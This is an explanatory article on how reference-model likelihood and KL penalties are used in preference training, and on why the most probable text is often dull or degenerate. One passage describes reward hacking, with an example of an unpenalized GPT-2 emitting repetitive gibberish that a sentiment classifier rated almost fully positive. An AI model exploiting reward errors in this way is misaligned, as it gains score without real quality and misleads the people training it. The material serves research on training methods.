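# Likelihood under the reference model: a safeguard against reward hacking or a bias toward dull text

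## Reference models, log-likelihood and the KL penalty

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a passage gives the probability of the whole passage. Researchers often use a frozen model, called the *reference model*, to compute this probability for text that another model wrote.

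Log-likelihood under a reference model has two uses. In reward-based training, it restrains the model, which loses part of its reward for producing text that is improbable under the reference. In evaluation, it serves as a score, on the assumption that more probable text is better. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used the same models for both purposes in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained a model to summarize Reddit posts and penalized it for diverging from its starting point, a model trained on human-written summaries. They also tested whether a summary's log-probability under such a model predicted which summaries people preferred.

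Both uses have raised the suspicion that they make text dull. The most probable text under a language model is often bland or repetitive, a form of what researchers call degeneration, so a rule that favours probable text may make the output duller as well as safer. Whether it does depends on what the rule measures, because a text's probability under the reference model is a different quantity from the trained model's closeness to the reference.

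### From tokens to log-likelihood

The probability a model assigns to a response y given a prompt x, written ρ(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it. The product does not include the probability of the prompt itself.

Suppose a model is given the prompt "How was the soup?" and assigns the three words of the response "It was good" probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. The probability of the response is their product, 0.1. Over hundreds of tokens such products become too small to handle, so practitioners add the logarithms instead: −0.69 − 0.22 − 1.39 = −2.30. This sum is the *log-likelihood* of the response, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. If the last word were "glorious", with a probability of 0.005, the log-likelihood would fall to −6.21.

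Each token adds a term that is zero or negative, so long texts have low log-likelihoods almost regardless of their quality. *Perplexity* corrects for length. It is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, which is 2.15 for "It was good" and 7.9 for "It was glorious". A perplexity of 2.15 means the text was about as predictable as a series of choices between two equally likely tokens.

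Log-likelihood and perplexity describe how a model scores a particular text, while *entropy* describes the model's whole distribution. Entropy is the average negative log-likelihood of the model's own samples. A model that picks among four responses with equal probability has an entropy of 1.39 nats. If it gives one of them a probability of 97 percent and the others 1 percent each, the entropy drops to 0.17 nats. A model with zero entropy gives the same response every time.

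*KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Suppose the reference model answers a prompt plainly with probability 0.9 and vividly with probability 0.1, while the model in training, called the *policy*, gives each answer half the time. The log-ratio of policy to reference probability is ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.59 for the plain answer and ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 for the vivid one. The average over the policy's own outputs is the divergence, 0.51 nats. Averaging over the reference's outputs and inverting the ratios gives 0.37 instead, so KL divergence depends on direction and is not a true distance. Lambert calls the first direction the reverse KL in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and notes that it grows large when the policy puts substantial probability where the reference puts little. The divergence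 is zero when the policy is identical to the reference, however varied the policy's output.

Nobody can sum over all possible responses, so in practice the KL divergence is estimated. In the procedure Lambert describes, the policy generates a response, both models score its tokens, and the program subtracts the reference model's log-likelihood from the policy's. The result for a single response can be negative, as it was for the plain answer above, even though the true average cannot be.

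### From a base model to a rewarded one

The standard method for training from human preferences is easiest to follow in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT. The method starts from a *base model*, here GPT-3, which has only learned to predict text from the internet.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to predict them, using about 13,000 prompts. This training raises the log-likelihood of the demonstrations and involves no reference model or reward.

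Next, the researchers fitted a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and each ranking broke down into pairs with a winner and a loser. For each pair the training minimizes

−log σ( r(x, winner) − r(x, loser) ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the winner scores 2 points more than the loser, the reward model is in effect predicting with probability 0.88 that a person would prefer it, and the loss is small, 0.13. If the scores are the wrong way round by the same margin, the loss is 2.13. Only differences count, so the zero point is arbitrary; Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the human demonstrations averaged zero.

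The last step is reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model, now called the policy, writes responses, and the reward model scores them. An algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model serves as the reference.

The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the preferences of some of their contractors, and these models predicted the other contractors' preferred response 69.6 percent of the time. A policy trained against such a *proxy reward* for long enough can find its errors. *Reward hacking* means exploiting those errors to gain proxy reward while true quality stagnates or falls.

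In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) deliberately trained one model without a penalty for drifting from the original model. It was trained to continue passages from novels with positive sentiment, as scored by a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. After a passage about a woman's love for a man, the trained model wrote "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" It wrote the same string after a passage about an exploded aircraft. The classifier rated this output 99.97 percent positive on average. Gibberish of this kind hardly occurs in real reviews, so the classifier's training had not determined what score it should get.

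The usual countermeasure is to change what the policy earns. With π for the policy and ρ for the reference, the reward for a single response becomes

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · ( log π(y | x) − log ρ(y | x) ).

Averaged over the policy's responses, the subtracted term is β times the KL divergence, and is called the *KL penalty*. Suppose one response has a proxy reward of 3.0 and a log-ratio of 15 nats, and another has a reward of 2.0 and a log-ratio of 2 nats. At β = 0.1, their rewards after the subtraction are 1.5 and 1.8, so training favours the second. At β = 0.03, they are 2.55 and 1.94, so training favours the first. Ziegler and colleagues used both coefficients, the larger for summaries of news articles and the smaller for summaries of Reddit posts.

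The reward model contributes a single score to R, for the finished response. The log-ratio in R is a sum over tokens, so a program can apply the penalty at each token, as Ouyang and colleagues did. When β is zero, the reference drops out of the objective and only expected reward remains.

### How the penalty entered the field

The idea is older than large language models. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to work on optimal control in the mid-2000s, in which a controller is penalized for departing from some default behaviour. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to neural networks that generate sequences, starting with melodies. A network trained to predict the next note produced tunes that wandered and repeated notes too often. The rules of music theory could serve as a reward, but the researchers did not trust them to capture everything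 that makes a tune good. So they kept a fixed copy of the original network and trained a second one to follow the rules while staying close to the copy. They did the same for molecules, with rewards for properties such as ease of synthesis.

In that paper, Jaques and colleagues tried two ways of using the frozen network. The simpler one added the network's log-probability for each note to the reward. The other subtracted the full KL divergence, which also contains the policy's own log-probability and so adds an entropy term. The best policy under the first objective is deterministic, always choosing the same note in the same situation, while the best policy under the second is stochastic.

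Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, a pretrained language model, using human judgments. They gave three reasons for the KL penalty. The first two were that it rewards entropy and keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. The third was specific to their style tasks, where people judged only whether a continuation was happy or descriptive, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. In those tasks, the reference model helped define good text as well as safeguarding the reward.

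They also found that a fixed β gave unpredictable results, because runs with different random seeds ended at different divergences. In some experiments they therefore set a target divergence and varied β, raising it by up to 2 percent per update when the divergence was too high and lowering it when it was too low. For happy continuations the target was 10 nats over 24 tokens. At that divergence, a typical continuation is about 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the reference.

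A year later, Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to deter the policy from collapsing onto a single mode and to keep its summaries from becoming too different from those the reward model was trained on. Ouyang and colleagues then applied it in training a general assistant, to limit over-optimization of the reward model.

### A base reference and a fine-tuned one

The reference model changed over these few years. Jaques and colleagues used a network trained only to predict data, while both Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues used a model already fine-tuned on human demonstrations. Papers do not always distinguish the two, and some call any reference "the base model".

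A base model spreads its probability over everything that might follow a prompt on the internet. "How was the soup?" might be followed by an answer, a second question or the next line of a short story. Fine-tuning on demonstrations moves nearly all of this probability onto answers in the demonstrators' style. Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts whose human-written summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long, so a 150-token summary would be improbable under their reference model because of its length alone. The same KL divergence therefore means different things under different reference models. A policy that exactly matches a narrow reference model has a divergence of zero but is as narrow as that model.

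Fine-tuning can change a reference model considerably. Ouyang and colleagues trained theirs for 16 passes over the demonstrations, although its loss on held-out demonstrations was getting worse after the first pass. They continued because the reward model's scores and people's ratings still improved. The fine-tuned model thus became worse at predicting new human-written answers while its own answers got better.

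Even a pretrained reference may be narrower than the model it came from. Ziegler and colleagues lowered GPT-2's *temperature* before using it. Temperatures below 1 exaggerate the differences between likely and unlikely tokens. At the temperature of 0.7 that they used for most tasks, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for two words become about 0.96 and 0.04. A policy that always picked the less likely word would have a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from the original model at that step, and 3.2 nats from the lower-temperature one.

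Reinforcement learning made InstructGPT worse at some standard language tasks. To counter this, Ouyang and colleagues supplemented the KL penalty with updates that raised the log-likelihood of text from the base model's pretraining data. These updates act on the probability that the policy gives to human writing, whereas the KL penalty acts on what the policy itself writes.

### Where the penalty is standard now

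Lambert reports that, as of 2026, most implementations of training from human preferences still use the KL penalty. The reference is usually the instruction-tuned model and sometimes an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. Most implementations no longer use a controller to adjust the penalty's coefficient, β. In *Lecture 10* of his course on the subject, Lambert describes a return to a small fixed coefficient and cites one open training library that sets it at 0.05.

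Common training software has the KL penalty built in. The *TRL documentation* covers a widely used open library from Hugging Face. The library's PPO trainer logs the mean divergence from the reference model and multiplies the summed per-token divergence by β. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, also uses a β to control how far the model departs from a reference. The training toolkit Swift sets this β to 0.1 by default.

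When an automatic check, such as comparing the answer with a known solution or running tests, replaces the reward model, many developers of reasoning models leave out the KL penalty. In Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a tool often used for such training, β is zero by default. However, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in reinforcement learning after pretraining, recommends a β of at least 0.001 for runs in which reward keeps rising while results on held-out tests fall.

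## Why the most probable text is often dull

The *mode* of a language model is its single most probable output. Even in a good model, the mode is often a repeated phrase, a platitude or empty text, even though the model learned its probabilities from human writing. Part of the reason is unrelated to language and can be shown with a biased coin.

### The mode and the ordinary sample

Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) explain the point in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* with a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. Heads is the better bet on every toss, so the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads. That sequence is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails, but its probability is only about 6.5 × 10⁻²³, so nobody should expect to see it. More than 10²⁸ sequences have exactly 60 heads, and together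 they come up 8 percent of the time. In about 97 percent of trials, the number of heads is between 50 and 70.

For 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence is all heads, with a negative log-likelihood of 51 nats. A sequence with 60 heads has a negative log-likelihood of 67 nats, which is also the entropy of the 100 tosses. Almost every sampled sequence has a negative log-likelihood near the entropy, while the all-heads sequence is eight standard deviations below it.

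Information theory has a name for sequences near the entropy. A sequence y of length T is *typical* if

| −(1/T) log p(y) − H | < ε,

where H is the entropy per symbol and ε is a small margin. The longer the run of tosses, the closer the total probability of the typical sequences comes to 1. By analogy, *typical text* is text whose negative log-likelihood is near the model's entropy, as an ordinary sample's is.

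At most points in a sentence, one next word is obvious and several others are less so, and writers sometimes choose a less obvious one. A text made only of obvious words is like 100 heads in a row from a coin biased toward heads. That sequence is the most probable one even under a perfect model of the coin, so a language model whose most probable text is dull has not necessarily learned badly. But unlike a coin toss, each word changes the odds of the next, which makes a language model's most probable text worse than the coin example suggests.

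### Searching for probable text

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) named the problem in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They compared methods of *decoding*, or choosing an output from a model's probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search extends several partial texts at each step and keeps the most probable results. Neither is sure to find the single most probable text, but both find text far more probable than an ordinary sample.

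For each method, the researchers used GPT-2 Large, which has 762 million parameters, to generate 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens. The passages continued the openings of web documents that GPT-2 had not seen in training. The researchers computed the passages' perplexity under GPT-2 and counted how many ended in a loop, a phrase repeated at least three times.

| Text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
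|---|---|---|
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Sampling from the 40 likeliest tokens | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Human writing | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Unrestricted sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |

One prompt was the start of a news story about the discovery of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search produced a continuation that credited the discovery to the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México, then repeated the university's name until the end of the passage. With a beam size of 64 or more, GPT-2 produced no continuation.

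Repetition loops reinforce themselves. When Holtzman and colleagues repeated a phrase in the model's input, its probability rose with each repetition, and this held for nearly every phrase they tried, including random ones. A person who had read the same sentence three times would also start to expect a fourth. But a method that always takes the most probable token can't leave the loop once it is caught in one.

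Better search would not help, because human writing is much less probable than the text beam search found. Beam search may have missed text with an even higher probability, but that text would be even further from the probability of human writing. Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that this gap is a permanent feature of language, because people avoid stating the obvious. They therefore doubted that larger models trained to predict the next word would remove it.

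### The unreliable tail and nucleus sampling

Unrestricted sampling failed in the opposite way, producing text that was too unpredictable. It continued the unicorn story with "Bolivian Cavalleros" who say "Lunch, marge." The sampled text had a perplexity of 22.73, nearly twice that of human writing, whereas samples from a perfect model would be about as predictable as the writing it learned from.

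Holtzman and colleagues blamed the tail of the distribution, the tens of thousands of tokens that each have a very low probability at a given step. The model overestimates their combined probability. Even a small excess matters over a whole passage. If a senseless token comes up once in 100 steps on average, only 13 percent of 200-token passages will contain none. Each senseless token also becomes part of the context for everything after it.

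Their remedy, *nucleus sampling*, cuts off the tail and samples from the rest. Suppose a story has reached "The door opened and in walked a", and the model's probabilities for the next word are 0.5 for "man", 0.2 for "woman", 0.15 for "dog", 0.1 for "priest" and 0.05 for "giraffe". With a threshold p of 0.9, the program adds words in order of probability until their total is at least 0.9, which takes the first four. It discards "giraffe", divides the remaining probabilities by their sum of 0.95, and draws the next word from the resulting distribution. The nucleus may hold a single word or hundreds, depending on how many fit the context. Sampling from a fixed number of top tokens can't adjust in this way, so it cuts off good words in some places and lets in bad ones in others.

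Holtzman and colleagues compared the methods using a score that combines human judgments with the model's probabilities and rises as generated text becomes harder to tell from human text. Nucleus sampling scored 0.97, unrestricted sampling 0.67 and sampling from the top 40 tokens 0.19. Top-40 sampling scored low because the measure is designed to penalize text that is more predictable than human writing, even if readers like it.

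### Empty translations

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found worse modes in translation than had been reported for open-ended text, even though the input fixes most of what a translation should say and the difference between the mode and an ordinary sample ought therefore to matter less. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* they computed the exact mode for 2,169 sentences translated from English into German. An exact search is possible because every added token lowers a translation's log-likelihood, so the program can abandon any partial translation that already scores below the best complete one.

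For 51.8 percent of the sentences, the most probable translation was the empty string. Exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation that runs from 0 to 100, while ordinary beam search scored 30.3. Beam search failed to find the most probable translation for 57.7 percent of the sentences, and it worked as well as it did only because of these failures.

Much of this happens because a text's probability is the product of its token probabilities. If a model gives each of the 40 tokens in a correct translation a probability of 0.8, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.00013. If the model also gives a probability of 0.001 to stopping immediately, the empty translation is more than seven times as probable. Consistent with this, the empty translation was the most probable output for nearly every source sentence of more than 40 tokens. With a larger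 and better model, it was still the most probable output for 25.8 percent of the sentences.

The most probable translations were poor mainly because they were the wrong length. Among translations of the right length, the most probable one was good. On the subset of sentences where Stahlberg and Byrne could run the comparison, exact search restricted to the length of the human translation scored 37.9, against 37.0 for beam search.

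A few bad examples can also give a model a bad mode, or most probable text. Yoshida and Goyal (2023) argue in *MAP's not dead yet* that a tiny amount of repetitive or empty text in the training data can make the mode of the data bad, and so the mode of any model that learns the data perfectly. Suppose one translation in 10,000 is blank by mistake, while the good translations of a long sentence are spread roughly evenly over a million wordings, so no good wording is as common as the blank. They found that the most probable texts of a given length were more fluent and more on topic than the unrestricted modes, although the language model LLaMA-7B still had several kinds of degenerate modes.

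*Making the Most of your Model* (2024) reports that the modes (the most probable outputs) of instruction-tuned models were usually good when they were not empty, but were more often empty for open-ended prompts. This would be expected if open-ended prompts spread probability over more good answers, leaving less for each.

### Where quality turns

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) studied text across the whole range of probabilities. They had GPT-2 continue the first 20 words of a text for another 30 tokens, and 146 crowdworkers rated continuations on a five-point scale. Ratings rose with log-likelihood up to −58.09 (about −1.9 nats per token, or a perplexity of about 7) and then fell. Zhang and colleagues called this fall in quality the *likelihood trap*.

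One prompt was about the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team. A sensible continuation about one of the players had a log-likelihood of −74, while one that repeated the prompt from the beginning had −14. A continuation of a different prompt broke down into a string of invented names and had a much lower log-likelihood of −229.

The turning point varies with the prompt, even for one model. When Zhang and colleagues used it as a cut-off, it excluded almost no samples for some prompts and nearly half for others. A good answer to a simple question can be very probable, unlike a good opening for a novel.

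### The expected information hypothesis

Meister, Wiher and colleagues offered an explanation for the turn that allows for this difference between prompts. They call a text's negative log-likelihood under a model q its information content, I(y), and write H(q) for the model's entropy. Their *expected information hypothesis* is that text which people perceive as human-like usually falls in the interval

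H(p) − ε ≤ I(y) ≤ H(p) + ε,

where p is the true distribution of natural language and ε is some margin. Nobody knows p, so a well-trained model q has to stand in for it. The reasoning is that people try to communicate efficiently without losing their audience. A text with too little information is boring, and one with too much is hard to follow.

To test the hypothesis, Meister and colleagues had GPT-2 medium write stories from WritingPrompts prompts and had BART, a model for rewriting text, summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They fine-tuned each model on its task and decoded from it in several ways, including greedy decoding, beam search and nucleus sampling. For each task and decoding strategy, five raters scored 200 examples from 0 to 7, judging stories for fluency and naturalness and summaries for quality and accuracy. The researchers also drew 100 samples for each prompt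 or article to estimate the model's entropy and the standard deviation σ of its information content.

In the main test, Meister and colleagues took the human-written text and the three machine texts that raters had ranked highest for each input, and counted how many had an information content within one standard deviation of the entropy (ε = σ). These texts fell inside the interval more often than random samples did, a difference significant at the 1 percent level. Texts inside the interval also had higher average ratings than texts outside it (p < 0.001), and the worst-rated texts tended to have much too little information.

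This is good evidence about text that is too probable but weak evidence about text that is too improbable, because most decoding methods favour probable text and fewer than 5 percent of the rated texts lay on the improbable side of the interval. The ratings of machine text are also more informative than the results for human text. Training fits a model's probabilities to human writing, so human writing will tend to lie near the model's entropy whatever raters think of it.

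Meister and colleagues warn that their hypothesis does not follow from the coin example. Claude Shannon defined the typical set for processes that are stationary and ergodic. In a stationary process, the odds of the next symbol depend on the symbols before it, not on its position in the sequence. In an ergodic process, one long sample is enough to estimate the statistics of the whole process. Most neural language models are neither stationary nor ergodic, partly because nothing can follow the token that ends a text, so there may be no fixed entropy per token for a text to be near.

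In *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) later proved a version of the theorem without these assumptions. They show that the log-perplexity of a long sample converges to the average entropy of the token distributions it was drawn from. But that average depends on the text itself. In a repetition loop, every next token is almost certain, so the perplexity and the average entropy are both low, and the loop counts as typical. The theorem describes what sampling produces, so a text can be typical in this sense without being good.

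### Locally typical sampling

If good text stays close to the entropy, a decoder could keep every word close to it. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) introduces such a method. The sentence about the door can illustrate its four steps.

1. Compute the entropy of the model's distribution over the next token. For the five words above it is 1.33 nats.
2. Measure how far each word's negative log-probability is from that entropy. The distance is 0.28 for "woman", 0.56 for "dog", 0.64 for "man", 0.97 for "priest" and 1.66 for "giraffe".
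3. Take words in order of distance, nearest first, until their probabilities add up to at least a threshold τ.
4. Rescale the probabilities of those words so that they sum to 1, and sample from them.

With τ at 0.3, locally typical sampling keeps "woman" and "dog" but excludes "man", the most probable word. Nucleus sampling with the same threshold would keep only "man". With thresholds of 0.9, both methods keep the same four words. When the model is nearly certain of the next word, entropy is low and locally typical sampling also chooses the most probable word.

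Locally typical sampling reduced repetition and was less sensitive to its threshold than the alternatives. Raters saw little difference in quality. On a scale from 1 to 5, stories from GPT-2 Large scored 4.15 with locally typical sampling at its best setting and between 4.09 and 4.13 with the other methods, while stories written by people scored 4.12.

### A correlate of quality

The same experiment is evidence against a strong reading of the expected information hypothesis. The perplexity of the stories under the model that wrote them ranged from about 7 to about 26, depending on the method, but their ratings barely differed. For news summaries, beam search was the best-rated method, at 4.35 against 4.31 for the human summaries, with a perplexity of 1.39 against 10.29. A summary has limited room for surprise, and beam search's summaries were rated highly even though they were far too probable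 by the hypothesis's standard.

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues had already held likelihood fixed by pairing samples drawn at a temperature of 0.7 with unrestricted samples of the same total log-likelihood. Raters clearly preferred the low-temperature samples, so something other than the total made the difference. It may have been how probability was distributed within the text, since a sentence can reach an ordinary total by combining clichés with nonsense. Zhang and colleagues also built a decoder that favoured sequences with a high overall likelihood but discarded any beyond the turning point. It did worse than every established method they compared it with.

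Closeness to the entropy is therefore best treated as a rough check for faults. Loops and platitudes lower a text's information content and gibberish raises it, so an extreme value is a warning sign. A value near the entropy shows only that the text has no fault large enough to move the average, not that it is accurate or interesting.

### Does the pattern hold for current models?

The experiments behind the hypothesis used models with fewer than a billion parameters. In *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, Sui (2026) tested 28 newer open models on stories from *The New Yorker* and from workshops for skilled writers. At each point in a story, a model scored the author's next sentence and then a continuation of the same length that it had sampled itself, without excluding unlikely tokens.

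The authors' sentences had two to four times the negative log-likelihood of the models' own. The ratio was between 2.07 and 2.33 for base models and above 3 for several instruction-tuned models, though instruction tuning hardly changed it for Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small. Within each family of base models, the ratio differed by at most 0.13 between the smallest and largest model, so Holtzman and colleagues were right, at least on this measure, to doubt that scale would help.

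In *MIXCE*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) found the opposite gap in GPT-2, which gave human text a higher average probability than its own unrestricted samples. They attributed this to its training objective, which penalizes a model heavily for giving human text too little probability but only lightly for spreading some probability over text that nobody would write. The material may partly explain the difference, since GPT-2 was continuing web pages like those it had learned from, for up to 200 tokens at a time, while Sui's models were predicting literary fiction one sentence at a time. Even so, the newer models' plain samples were too predictable in the fiction task, although they were produced without a search for probable text.

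Sui also tested whether more surprising continuations were better, using quality scores from a reward model trained on expert preferences. More surprising continuations tended to score higher, but the correlations were small, averaging 0.07 for human sentences and 0.11 for machine ones. In about a third of the combinations of model and story collection, quality rose with surprise and then fell. The peak for machine text was 1.5 standard deviations above the average surprise, whereas the expected information hypothesis would put it at the average. The correlations are too small to establish which level of surprise is best, but they suggest that current models write fiction that is too predictable.

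For models trained on human preferences, better text can even be less likely under the model before that training. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* that, among large collections of text sampled from an ideally trained model, those with higher average reward have lower average log-likelihood under the model before preference training. They measure quality by the reward model's score, which includes that model's errors.

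### Too probable and too improbable

Incoherence is easier to see than dullness. In *Before and After Temperature*, Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer 500 creative prompts at temperatures of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5. Two AI judges, instructed to penalize incoherence, ranked the three answers to each prompt by creativity. Both ranked the answer at 1.5 last on almost every prompt. They put 0.8 first only somewhat more often than 0.3. GPT-4o, for example, put 0.8 first on 293 prompts and 0.3 first on 217, counting ties. Three of the researchers ranked 150 sets of answers without knowing the temperatures. They also put 1.5 last and could hardly separate the other two.

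The test was coarse because it used only three temperatures, and 1.5 was extreme. At that temperature, the sampled token was outside the 200 most probable at 88 percent of positions. A temperature of 0.3 is also some way from the mode. Parupudi and colleagues left out greedy decoding because its output had visibly degenerated. Still, a reader who sees a single answer will notice nonsense at once and may not mind a safe choice. The drawback of safe choices is easier to see across many answers or in a long one.

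Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, tend to loop when decoding favors the most probable text. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) describes models that repeatedly return to the same mistaken line of thought under greedy or low-temperature decoding. Raising the temperature reduces the looping but doesn't correct the errors in learning that cause it. According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), developers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1 for such models, partly to avoid loops.

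Even where answers are simply right or wrong, likelihood seems to work better as a minimum requirement than as something to maximize. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) reports an experiment on mathematics and common-sense questions that accepted every answer whose log-probability was above a threshold, then compared these verdicts with an AI judge's. Raising a very low threshold quickly made the verdicts more accurate, because very improbable answers were mostly wrong. Between −2.5 and −1.0 there was little further gain, and above −1.0 accuracy fell. Part of that fall is inevitable because a strict threshold also rejects correct answers, so it does not prove that the most probable answers were worse. It does mean that likelihood had stopped separating good answers from bad. A minimum requirement uses likelihood where it is informative, but a rule that always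 rewards higher likelihood continues beyond that range and, in open-ended writing, favors repetitive or empty text.

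## What the KL penalty rewards: likelihood and variety

The KL penalty rewards likelihood and variety equally. The policy that scores best on the two combined reproduces the reference model's ordinary samples rather than always producing the most probable text.

### Splitting the penalty

The KL divergence is the average of log π(y) − log ρ(y) over the policy's own responses, where π is the policy and ρ the reference model. The prompt stays fixed, so the formulas here omit it. Reversing the sign and separating the logarithms gives

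−KL(π ‖ ρ) = E_π[log ρ(y)] + H(π).

E_π[log ρ(y)] is the average log-likelihood of the policy's responses under the reference model, and H(π) is the policy's entropy. Subtracting the KL penalty from the reward is therefore the same as adding β times this average log-likelihood and β times the entropy.

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Four policies then compare as follows.

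| Policy | Expected reference log-likelihood | Entropy | Sum (−KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first response | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Same probabilities as the reference | −1.14 | 1.14 | 0 |
| Each response a quarter of the time | −1.70 | 1.39 | −0.31 |
| Always the fourth response | −3.00 | 0 | −3.00 |

If only likelihood counted, the best policy would always give the most likely response, or mode, because mixing in less likely responses would lower the average. This is why Jaques and colleagues' simpler objective, which lacked an entropy term, had a deterministic best policy. Without any other reward, that policy would always produce the mode, which in language may be an empty string or a loop.

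Adding the entropy changes the ranking. The sum cannot exceed zero, because KL divergence is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the policy's probabilities equal the reference's. A policy trained only on the penalty would therefore end up with the same distribution of responses as the reference model. Their average negative log-likelihood would be 1.14 nats, exactly the reference's entropy, so they would be typical samples rather than the single most likely response.

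Producing text that is probable under the reference model is therefore different from staying close to the reference distribution, and the two goals can conflict. The policy that always gives the first response produces the most probable text possible, yet its KL divergence from the reference is 0.69 nats. The policy that gives each response a quarter of the time produces much less probable text, but its divergence is only 0.31 nats.

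The penalty on a single response depends on the log-ratio of the two models, not on the reference log-likelihood alone. When the policy equals the reference, every response has a log-ratio of zero, whether it is common or rare. If training then raises the probability of the first response to 0.9 and shrinks the others in proportion, the fourth falls to 0.01. With β at 0.1, the penalty now subtracts 0.06 from the reward for the first response and adds 0.16 to the reward for the fourth, which is the response the reference model would produce least often.

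### The best policy for a given reward

With a reward r(y) added, training maximizes

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ ρ).

Taking β outside and collecting the terms under one average gives

J(π) = β E_π[ log( ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) − log π(y) ].

The products ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not sum to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z, turns them into a probability distribution,

π*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

and in terms of this distribution the objective is

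J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on the policy, so J increases only when the policy gets closer to π*, and it is highest when the policy equals π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for agents, with an agent's whole trajectory in place of a response.

Z is a sum over every possible text and nobody can compute it, but it cancels when one response is compared with another. For two responses a and b,

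log[ π*(a) / π*(b) ] = log[ ρ(a) / ρ(b) ] + ( r(a) − r(b) ) / β.

The optimum starts from the reference model's odds and shifts them according to the difference in reward divided by β. If all four responses in the example earn the same reward, the optimum is the reference model for every β. If the fourth response earns 1 point more than the others, the optimum depends heavily on β.

| Reward | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Odds of fourth against first |
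|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, any β | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Fourth earns 1 more, β = 1 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Fourth earns 1 more, β = 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.999 | about 2,200 |

At β = 1, the policy is slightly more varied than the reference, with an entropy of 1.25 nats compared with 1.14, because the reward makes a rare response more likely. Lowering β to 0.1 with the same reward leaves almost no variety.

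Without the entropy term, the policy would maximize the average of r(y) + β log ρ(y) and would always give the same response, the first for β above 0.43 and the fourth for β below it. In both cases this response is the mode of π*, since the same response maximizes both ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) and r(y) + β log ρ(y).

### The reference model as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula for π* as an instance of Bayes' rule, which multiplies a hypothesis's prior probability by the strength of the evidence for it and rescales the results. The reference model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. In the example, one extra point of reward is evidence of 2.7 to 1 for the fourth response at β = 1, and of 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.1. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise describes a strong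 penalty as producing a modest update and a very weak one as coming close to treating the evidence as certain.

On this reading, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty approximates the posterior by variational inference, which means choosing the member of a family of distributions with the smallest KL divergence from the target. Training reduces the model's divergence from the target, π*, but usually increases its divergence from the reference model, since it starts as a copy of that model.

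Korbak and colleagues use this to explain what the penalty prevents. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or splits it among several if they tie. They stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible response. With a flawless reward for poems, the best policy would still write the same poem every time for a given prompt. Loss of variety is therefore a separate problem from reward hacking, although the penalty addresses both.

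Korbak and colleagues argue that a full distribution is useful even for translations and summaries, where someone may want only the single best output. Their reasons are that the distribution shows how uncertain the model is and that the most probable output is often poor.

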